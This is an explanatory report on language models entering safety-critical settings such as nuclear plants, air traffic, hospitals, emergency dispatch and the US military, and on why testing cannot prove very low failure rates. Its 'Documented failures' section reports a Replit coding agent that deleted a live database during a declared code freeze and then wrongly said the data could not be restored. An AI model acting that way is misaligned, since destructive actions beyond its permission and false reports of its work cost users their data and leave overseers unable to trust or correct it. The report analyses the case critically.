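# Language Models in Critical Systems: The Missing Science

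## The claim and the terms it uses

Language models are computer programs that produce text. They are used in chatbots and in tools that write software, summarise medical notes or turn a driver's spoken request into commands for a car. Hospitals, armed forces and vehicle makers have begun using them, or planning to, in places where a mistake can injure someone. Many researchers argue that this is happening before anyone understands well enough how and when the models fail, and that only basic research can provide that understanding. Others reply that people have often made technologies safe before they understood them.

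### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network has layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number, and a large model has billions or even trillions of these numbers. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct token more probable. This stage covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers or software checks them, and further training makes the kinds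 of answers that score well more likely.

When a user sends a question, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the text so far ends with "the usual adult dose is", several numbers may be quite probable, and the software picks one of them. The model does not look up the dose unless somebody has connected it to a drug database. Many recent models generate intermediate working before they answer, which improves the answer on hard problems, but they generate this too one token at a time. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over several steps. Some of the text it generates is a command, other software executes the command, and the result goes back into the model's input.

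As a result, such a program can answer the same question differently on different occasions, or give different answers to two questions that a person would regard as the same. This matters to anyone who wants to test it.

### Why there is no specification to check it against

A conventional component is built to a written specification. The specification for an infusion pump's controller, for example, might require the flow to stop within a fixed time after a sensor detects air in the tube. Programmers write code to meet that requirement, and reviewers can check the code against it line by line. In a component that learns from data, a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

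For a language model, those examples come from all over the internet, and hardly anyone wrote them to define correct behaviour in a clinic or a car. The training objective does not define it either. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting the next word overlaps only partly with what developers want, which is accurate and useful help. Developers do write down how they would like a model to behave, and a company that deploys one can put plain-language instructions before every conversation. But such a text is a target for training or one more input to the network, and no step in the construction forces the model to comply with it. For many tasks, it is also hard to see what a complete specification would look like. To specify how to summarise patient records, for example, somebody would have to set out what a good summary may leave out for every possible record.

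*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) describes how buying a general-purpose model from an AI company changes a car maker's position. The car maker could once require good practice at every stage, from collecting the data to testing the finished model. Now it has no control over the training data and little access to the technical details, but it must still show that the vehicle is safe.

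### Terms from safety engineering

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical system | An engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment | A hospital ventilator |
| Failure mode | A distinct way in which a system can go wrong, with its causes and effects | A voice-controlled car steers too late because the model takes several seconds to answer |
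| Failure rate | Expected failures per hour of operation, or per request | One wrong dose per 10,000 prescriptions |
| Operating domain | The range of conditions for which engineers have designed and tested a system | Daytime driving on dry freeways |
| Reliability | The probability that a system does its job under stated conditions for a stated time or number of requests | A 99.9 percent chance that a backup generator runs through a 24-hour power cut |
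| Calibration | Agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right | Of the diagnoses a model gives with 90 percent confidence, nine in ten are correct |
| Worst-case guarantee | A proven limit that holds for every permitted input, as opposed to a prediction about the average | A proof that a brake controller always responds within 10 milliseconds |
| Redundancy | Several components for one job, so that one can fail without the system failing | Radar that still detects a pedestrian when the camera does not |
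| Safety case | A written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A railway's documented argument that its new signals will keep two trains off the same stretch of track |

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is "safe enough" when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. The National Academies note that this level is different for a commercial airliner than for the same aircraft in military service.

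Some of these terms are hard to apply when the component is a language model. One difficulty is deciding which systems count as safety-critical. The National Academies committee did not focus on purely software systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledged that their failure can also cause harm. A model that drafts appointment letters in a hospital is hardly safety-critical, but it becomes part of a safety-critical system once staff rely on it to decide which caller gets the next ambulance.

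Failure rates need more care, because engineers and AI researchers count in different units. People who build control systems usually count failures per hour. Tests of language models give failures per request. The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

failures per hour = requests per hour × probability of failure per request

A model that fails once in a million requests will fail about once every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks, if it handles 1,000 requests an hour. The National Academies give an error rate of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, but they don't state a unit. If the rate is per hour, a model handling 1,000 requests an hour, each of which could cause a failure on its own, would need a failure probability of 10⁻¹² per request. They contrast the baseline with an image classifier that is right 97 percent of the time. The comparison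 is loose because the 97 percent is per image, but the gap is very large in any unit.

Reliability can be calculated from the failure rate and the number of requests in a job. With one failure in 10,000 requests, the chance of completing 1,000 requests without a failure is 0.9999 raised to the power 1,000, or about 90 percent. This assumes that failures are independent, which they may well not be. If an unusual phrase in a referral letter confuses a model, every letter with that phrase is at risk. The measured failure rate therefore also depends on the mix of requests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)* frames the practical question as how often a failure occurs in realistic use, rather than whether it can occur at all.

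Failure modes and operating domains are both hard to specify for a program that accepts any text. A valve can stick open or shut, and an engineer can list the consequences of each. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems (2025)* lists fifteen failure modes for software built on language models, including calls to the wrong tool, reasoning that drifts off course over many steps, and changes in behaviour when the model's version changes, but nobody can say that such a list is complete. A driver can see whether a car is within an operating domain such as daytime driving on dry freeways. But the National Academies observe that a general-purpose model covers a far broader range of topics than earlier systems, and that this range is correspondingly harder to characterise for safety purposes. A hospital can impose a narrower domain, such as discharge summaries for adult patients in English, but it must still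 find out whether the model behaves uniformly within that domain.

### What "fundamental science" means here

In this debate, fundamental science means knowledge that lets an engineer predict, before a model is used, when it will fail, how often and how badly. Structural engineers, for example, can use the dimensions of a slender steel column and the stiffness of the steel to calculate the load at which the column will buckle, even before anyone has built it. Equivalent knowledge about a language model would let an engineer predict, from a description of a clinic and its patients, which kinds of record the model will misread, what share of them it will get wrong, and how large the errors will be.

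A regularity found by experiment would be enough for this if it held in untested conditions; a full account of what goes on inside the network is not required. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the ability to predict behaviour before an experiment as central to scientific understanding, and grants that AI research has some of it. Scaling laws, for example, predict a network's average error at the end of training from the amount of data and computation, but not which requests it will get wrong. Nguyen also finds no dependable general test for whether an input is too far from the training data for a network to handle. In Nguyen's account, testing and monitoring currently substitute for the understanding that other engineering fields start from.

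In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call present understanding "primitive" but expect a theory to emerge. It would describe training and performance in the aggregate, and would favour accurate predictions about the average over worst-case guarantees. Such a theory might do much to answer the question of "how often", but it might not yet help an engineer worried about the one request in a million that kills a patient.

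Careful engineering takes an unpredictable component as given and builds safeguards around it, such as a narrower operating domain, a second sensor, an alarm, or a doctor who signs off. This doesn't require a theory of the component, but it does require some idea of how often the safeguards will miss the errors they are meant to catch, which makes the distinction between engineering and science less clear. The National Academies' position falls near that boundary. They say that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot reach the required failure rates, so engineers must design systems that reach them with imperfect parts, and to do that they need to understand how those parts fail.

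### Four claims in one

The claim that language models have entered critical systems without the science to support them contains four assertions, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. People use language models in critical settings. Records can settle this, but "use" covers a lot. Feakins and colleagues sort the automotive cases into a range that runs from voice recognition for entertainment, through hazard analysis and live explanations of what the car is doing, to control of the vehicle itself. The assertion could be true of advice and false of control. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, objected when a colleague wrote of language models inexorably replacing ordinary code in safety-critical systems. In most of the industries Ladkin knows, formal standards still govern that code.

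2. Nobody can yet predict their failures. Bengio and colleagues, with evidence up to December 2025, report that even developers often cannot anticipate specific failure modes or demonstrate that they will not occur. A better average score would not refute this. A method that forecast the failure rate in a hospital where no one had tried the model, and turned out to be right, would.

3. What is missing is basic research, and not only careful engineering. This is the hardest of the four to test, because a failed system never shows by itself which of the two it lacked. The clearest evidence against it would be a system that contained a language model and met an established safety target through safeguards alone, at least for that kind of use.

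4. The gap causes harm or unmanaged risk. Harm means injury or damage that someone can trace to a model's failure. Unmanaged risk means that an organisation runs the system without a sound estimate of how often it fails and how badly, or without having shown that the risk is tolerable. No one need have been hurt yet. But the phrase should not stretch to cover every uncertainty. A hospital that has measured the model's errors on its own patients, and has shown that its doctors catch nearly all of them, is managing the risk whatever the state of the theory.

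Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The second could be true and the fourth false if safeguards catch the failures that nobody foresaw. The fourth could be true and the third false if the injuries came from carelessness that any competent safety engineer would have prevented. In public argument, people often mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

### The reply

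Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made an early and well-known version of the claim in December 2017, when he told the machine-learning conference NIPS that the field had become a kind of alchemy. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes his view that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that "govern health care". More recent sources take the same side. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)* argues that military systems built on such models must meet the risk thresholds already in force for other safety-critical systems. *Does current AI represent a dead end*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, argues that recent AI has made responsible engineering harder. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy research organisation, wants public money for the missing research.

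Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, answered Rahimi the next day, as Synced (2017) reported. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He also argued that waiting for theory had done harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years when no one could prove that training them would succeed, although in practice it did.

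The argument is strong when applied to safety. Regulators can approve a drug whose mechanism is obscure because trials have measured its benefits and harms in patients, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. Nguyen makes the general point that medicine gets reliable results from partial understanding. People are also opaque. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, Derek Jones (2025) replied to a colleague on a safety engineers' mailing list who had complained that a language model's behaviour is a mystery even to its creators: "The same can be said about humans." Societies license pilots and surgeons on the basis of examinations and supervised practice, without first requiring a theory of the brain.

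People who make this reply accept the second assertion, that the failures of language models are hard to predict. They reject the third because they think trials, safeguards and monitoring can make up for what the science cannot yet do.

It is less clear how far these comparisons carry over. LeCun was defending a way of doing research, and the fact that inventions came before theories does not show how many people the inventions hurt in between. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, quoted in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, objects that earlier engineering of this sort rested on natural science, whereas deep learning started from a metaphor about the brain. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because a tired surgeon's mistakes are limited to that surgeon's work, while a fault in a widely used model can appear on the same day in every hospital that runs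 it. A drug stays the same compound after its trial, but a supplier can replace a language model with a new version in an afternoon, and someone then has to decide how much of the old trial still applies.

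## Records of language models in critical settings

By late 2026, people in US nuclear plants, hospitals, emergency call centres and the armed forces were using language models. In most of the uses these organisations have described publicly, the model finds documents or drafts text, and a person checks the result. It is therefore hard to judge the risk of a model in a critical setting without knowing what it does there. The roles below differ in who or what must catch an error before it causes harm.

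| Role | What the model does | What has to catch an error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Retrieves passages and often summarises them | The reader, who can open the original | A search for a reactor's maintenance procedures |
| Advising a person | Recommends or explains something | The person's own judgement | A suggestion that two planned power-line repairs conflict |
| Drafting for approval | Writes a record, message or order that takes effect once someone approves it | The approver's review | A note on a patient's visit, which the doctor signs |
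| Acting alone | Issues commands that other software carries out | Limits on what the commands can do | An agent that edits a database |

### Nuclear plants

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's only remaining nuclear plant, and describes it as the first in the country to install generative AI on site. The tool, Neutron Enterprise, comes from a start-up named Atomic Canyon. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* reports that staff first used it to search the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public documents, which run to millions of pages. PG&E planned to add the plant's own procedures and reports in the third quarter of 2025. It estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on such searches. The software runs on processors at the plant, with no cloud connection, so that internal documents do not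 leave the site.

The search has two steps. Atomic Canyon's own models, which it calls FERMI, turn each passage and the worker's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The software then generates a short summary. Either step can go wrong. Trey Lauderdale, who founded Atomic Canyon, argues that the risk is low because a worker who doesn't find something can go back to the old way of searching. That is true when the worker can see that the search failed, but a worker who asks for every procedure on a valve and gets four of the five has little reason to look for the fifth. A wrong summary is easier to catch because the worker can still read the original document.

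Neutron Enterprise does not control the reactor. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, compares it to a "copilot" and says it is not a "decision-maker". Lauderdale told The Markup that he did not want AI running a nuclear plant "right now". A state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the press, made two fact-finding visits, and reported no safety concerns.

Atomic Canyon has since offered a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to every commercial nuclear plant in the US. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and industry standards. It also finds records of similar events at other plants and lets the user ask about them. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants, was among the companies that piloted NIVA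 for six months. NIVA does not control a reactor either. The account comes largely from the company and gives neither an error rate nor the number of users. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant. That would be a larger step than the move from one plant to the whole fleet, because staff would be asking a model for help with a problem they had not yet solved.

### Air traffic and power grids

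The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is using AI to plan air traffic, but it is not clear that a language model is involved. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, described an $875 million programme to make US airspace more efficient, which critics said would leave bigger air traffic control problems unsolved. The programme's software platform, SMART, combines 200 streams of data and recommends how to manage the airspace and schedule flights, according to the FAA's launch announcement. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reported that SMART covered all 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic by 12 November 2026, and that members of Congress had earlier raised concerns about testing and oversight.

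SMART is good evidence that AI has reached air traffic management, but not that language models have, because programmers can build such a system from statistical forecasts and older kinds of machine learning, which are also called AI. The FAA has described SMART as a data aggregator that does not feed the air traffic control system. It therefore advises the people who plan traffic flows, and controllers still keep aircraft apart by other means.

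The best-established example from power grids is a pilot that CAISO, the operator of California's grid, announced in July 2025. It would test whether Genie, a generative-AI program from the software company OATI, could process reports of planned maintenance for grid engineers, who have to work out how each outage would affect the rest of the network. Such a tool does not open or close circuit breakers, but it could contribute to a bad decision by leaving out a line that is due to be switched off.

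### Hospitals and emergency calls

The best-documented large-scale use of language models is the AI scribe, which drafts records of patients' visits in hospitals. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note, and the doctor corrects and signs the note. The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, reported that 7,260 of its physicians used scribes in about 2.58 million patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. Several US health systems have also used language models since 2023 to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians edit the drafts before sending them.

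AI scribes and similar tools draft notes for a doctor to approve, but the next doctor treats the signed note as fact. If a draft records "no allergy to penicillin" when the patient described one, and a tired doctor signs it, the error can affect the patient's care months later. Determining whether these tools help or harm patients overall requires clinical trials.

Aurelian, which makes a voice assistant for emergency dispatch centres, said in August 2025 that more than a dozen US centres were using it for non-emergency calls. The assistant takes down the details of a noise complaint or a stolen wallet without a human operator, and transfers the caller to a dispatcher if it detects a real emergency. Most of this work is harmless, but the transfer is critical because the model handles the call alone until then. People in danger sometimes ring the non-emergency number, and they don't always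 describe what is happening as an emergency.

### The US armed forces

The US Department of Defense has published larger user figures than any civilian organisation described here. Its service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial language models through a portal called GenAI.mil, which the department opened in December 2025 for office work and similar tasks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The portal had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

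The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another official. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than it has had in total, so either the officials counted different things or one figure was out of date.

The Pentagon's generative AI portal began with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported the arrival of two competitors at the end of August in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Oliverio (2026) explained in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that the military version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Mazol said that the department would also put the most advanced commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

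Much of the department's use of language models is for drafting. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives one example. A badly drafted report to Congress can embarrass the department but will rarely injure anyone. The department's agents are harder to assess. Harper cites an official who said in April 2026 that staff had built 100,000 of them on the portal, but the number does not show what the agents are allowed to do. An agent that fills in travel forms counts the same as one that orders spare parts for helicopters. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that it needed to make sure its models were "fit for purpose", but Stanley was mainly worried about the cost and supply of computing power, not about errors.

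In another report that week, Harper wrote that more than 100,000 personnel also use the Maven Smart System. Maven combines battlefield data and helps staff choose targets, so it is much closer to the use of force than an office portal is. But it began with image recognition, and its user count does not show how many people rely on a language model when they use it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

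In February 2026 Anthropic and its customer, the Department of Defense, argued in public over whether language models were reliable enough to act alone. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on classified networks, where the company said staff used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance within the US, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

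On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. In the military's view, the law and the chain of command set the limits, and a supplier's contract should not add to them.

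The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks and said it preserved human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law.

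The dispute is useful but narrow evidence. Companies seldom tell a large customer that their product is not good enough, so Amodei's statement deserves some weight, even though Anthropic gains from a reputation for caution. Neither side based its public case on a measured failure rate. Anthropic gave a judgement about reliability, and the department replied that it should make such judgements itself. The dispute also does not show that anyone had put a language model in charge of a weapon.

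### What the Carnegie study adds

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, is the broadest recent statement of the first assertion, that these systems are in critical use. It argues that AI is becoming essential to running the US energy grid, transport and communications, and that its adoption is outpacing the means of guarding against the risks. The study draws on a year of research into AI and critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky also collected best practices from their experience of managing risk when organisations bring new technology into critical systems, and applied them to AI.

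Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The study describes two ways AI could make matters worse. Data centres need power, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these increasingly need AI, so a failure could spread in either direction. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be left who can step in when something goes wrong.

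The authors want federal and state governments, businesses and other bodies to hold AI to the resilience standards that engineers already apply to other technology in critical systems. They want this done now because changing course will cost far more once operators have built their procedures around AI. In the debate over missing science, this is mostly a call for careful engineering.

The study is about AI in general. It contrasts a bank's faulty fraud alert with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at an electric or water utility, and neither system needs a language model. The study supports the view that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, but it doesn't show how many control rooms rely on a language model.

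### Documented failures

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to alter nothing without permission, but it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then generated a message stating that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

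Nobody was hurt, and a database of business contacts is not a safety-critical system. The case still shows what can happen when a written instruction is the main barrier between an agent and a destructive command. The freeze was only text in the model's input, and the agent still had permission to delete data. Software teams have kept test and live data apart for decades, and engineers could have prevented the loss by doing the same, without knowing why the model ignored the freeze. The loss reflects a failure of engineering at least as much as a gap in the science. An agent with similar permissions on a hospital's prescription records could cause physical harm in the same way.

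Cases with an injured person are harder to trace. In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who had spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after he consulted ChatGPT and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot. They asked it a similar question and got an answer that included bromide, which makes his account plausible but does not show what he had asked or what warnings he had received. He was using a consumer chatbot at home, where no clinician was checking the answers.

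### The outages of November 2026

Over five days in November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for nearly 24 hours, the FAA stopped departures across the US, and JPMorgan Chase's payment systems broke down for several hours. On television, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry that programs that write code and repair themselves might be overwhelming older systems. In the same interview, he called the incidents "all individually unrelated", according to Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (2026). In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that AI appeared to be partly responsible. The trade-press headline *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) also attributed the outages partly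 to AI.

The ground stop is the only one of the three with a detailed public explanation. It began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, when a flood of messages on the FAA's telecommunications network disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 high-altitude centres. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) records that the network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Engineers found the excess traffic at two sites, in Amarillo, Texas, and El Dorado, Arkansas, and the network stabilised once they blocked both. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

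On 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress what had gone wrong in El Dorado, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians tried and failed to install a new router on 21 October. They came back on 13 November and had trouble again because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line, but a technician "forced it through". That set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which spread across the network.

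In Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026), L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says a recent switch from copper to fibre on one circuit had made worse. It has asked the manufacturer to change the software. Bedford put more weight on a bad installation and L3Harris on the equipment, and each has an obvious interest in their own version. But both describe a fault in network hardware and its configuration, and neither attributes it to AI. The FAA also said that the outage had nothing to do with SMART, which had reached the last of the 22 centres by the day before.

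Most of what is publicly known about the other two outages comes from the companies themselves. Microsoft blamed heavier traffic, reduced server capacity and a software bug that had gone unnoticed since July, and said AI agents were not involved. Lichtenberg reported that Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises, and that an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release earlier that day. Marcus told Lichtenberg he doubted the companies were being fully candid, and suggested that outside researchers might learn more from public logs.

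On the evidence so far, the November outages should not count as failures of language models. Marcus offers general reasons for suspicion: inexperienced people using AI to write software they don't understand, agents with unrestricted internet access, and attackers who exploit both. None of these ties a model to a particular outage. He could still be right that AI-written code is making such bugs more common. Microsoft's denial concerned agents, and it does not rule out that a language model helped someone write the faulty code in July.

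### Why counts of incidents give no failure rate

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often language models fail, because a failure rate also depends on the number of requests.

Comparing the safety of language models across settings requires the number of uses as well as the number of errors. Suppose one hospital reports 12 serious errors in 1.2 million AI-drafted notes and another reports 3 in 30,000. The first has four times as many errors, but the second has ten times the error rate, at one in 10,000 notes compared with one in 100,000. The same applies to comparisons over time. If incidents double while use triples, the rate of incidents per use falls by a third.

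The number of failures is uncertain as well, because someone has to notice a failure and then report it:

reported incidents = requests × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported

A model that makes one serious error in 10,000 requests will make about 100 errors in a million requests. If hospital staff notice half of these errors and report a fifth of those they notice, the hospital will have 10 reports, and the apparent error rate will be a tenth of the true one. If the hospital then trains its staff to look for errors, they will report more of them, and the model will seem to be getting worse. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on news reports, so they also reflect what journalists find interesting. Journalists are more likely to cover a model that deletes a database than one that writes a slightly wrong discharge summary, though the summary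 may do more harm.

Car crash records have the same problem. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and certain driver-assistance systems, but it warns that the totals are not adjusted for miles driven.

Most of the figures for language models in critical settings can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't count requests. GenAI.mil's figure is 1.7 million users. If half a million heavy users each make between 2 and 40 requests on a working day, they make between 1 and 20 million in total. A failure rate based on the user count could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20, even if everyone agreed on what counts as a failure. NIVA's figure is the length of its pilot, six months. The 100,000 military agents may have run once each or thousands of times a day.

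The Permanente Medical Group's 2.58 million encounters are an exception, since they come close to a count of the notes that scribes drafted. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of errors, including the ones no one noticed. A hospital can estimate that count by picking signed notes at random and having clinicians compare each with a recording of the visit. As a hypothetical example, if 6 notes in a sample of 3,000 contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 0.2 percent, with a plausible range from about 0.07 to 0.44 percent. Across 2.58 million encounters, a rate of 0.2 percent would mean roughly 5,000 notes with serious errors. This kind of audit requires recordings, but in 2024 the scribe company Nabla, whose product about 30,000 clinicians were using, said that it deleted them to protect patients' data. One compromise would be to keep a small random sample for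 a few weeks with the patients' consent.

Useful reports would record different things for each role. For document search, specialists could search by hand for a sample of questions and count the relevant documents the tool missed. For advice, an organisation would have to record each recommendation, what the person did next and how it turned out. For drafts, comparing the model's version with the approved one shows which errors the reviewer caught, and a random audit gives an estimate of those the reviewer missed. For agents, the log should contain every command, including those that a safeguard blocked, because blocked commands show how often only the safeguard prevents an accident. Every report should also give the model's version and the number of requests it handled, so that figures from before and after an update are not combined.

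Similar records could settle part of the argument over November's outages. If companies recorded which software changes a language model had drafted and who had reviewed them, investigators could compare how often those changes caused failures with how often human-written changes did.

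## How much testing would prove a model safe enough

Incident reports don't give a failure rate because nobody counts the total number of requests. A tester knows that number, so a test should show how often a model fails before anyone relies on it. This is practical for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. For any software, measuring rates far below that takes more test cases than anyone can run and check.

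### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability p, and the failures are independent. The chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n requests and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p that remains is the solution of

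(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 requests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the model fails no more than once in 1,000 requests. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of requests needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. For 99 percent confidence, the tester needs about 4,600 requests. If the model fails during the test, the tester can still reach 95 percent confidence with a longer test, which takes about 4,700 requests with one failure and about 6,300 with two.

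Many safety tests of language models are small by this standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers to a set of 520 prompts could still give one to as many as one prompt in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts 73 percent of the time. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to show that a model fails no more than once in 1,000.

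A hypothetical hospital assistant answers a million questions a year. The last column assumes that a clinician takes two minutes to check each answer and works 1,700 hours a year.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failures per year at that rate | Test questions without a failure | Time to check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 7 months |
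| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 3 million | 59 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 years | 3 billion | 59,000 years |

A hospital could run the tests in the first two rows, and a large supplier could run those in the third. Whether one failure in 100,000 is good enough depends on what a failure does and who might catch it. A hospital could accept ten misleading answers a year about visiting hours, but it might not be able to accept ten wrong doses of a blood thinner.

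For aircraft, the most often quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite it from FAA advisory circular AC 25.1309-1A. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

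### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot establish such rates for any complex software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs from a program had brought its failure probability below one in 1,000 per input. If the improvement continued at the same pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to bring a program that processes ten inputs a second down to a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

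The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no other information, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. A good record with earlier products helps little. If a team's method has met the target in ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will meet it. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft.

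Both papers are about proving reliability. A program may well be that reliable, but nobody can know until people have used it for a very long time, so the lack of a proof isn't evidence that a system is dangerous.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than they run. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing cuts the expected time to the first failure from over a million years to about 16 months. Many uses of language models also involve few inputs, and a supplier can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it. This is the main obstacle for a hospital, because nobody can tell in a tenth of a second whether a summary of a patient's record has left out something important.

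### What is new about language models

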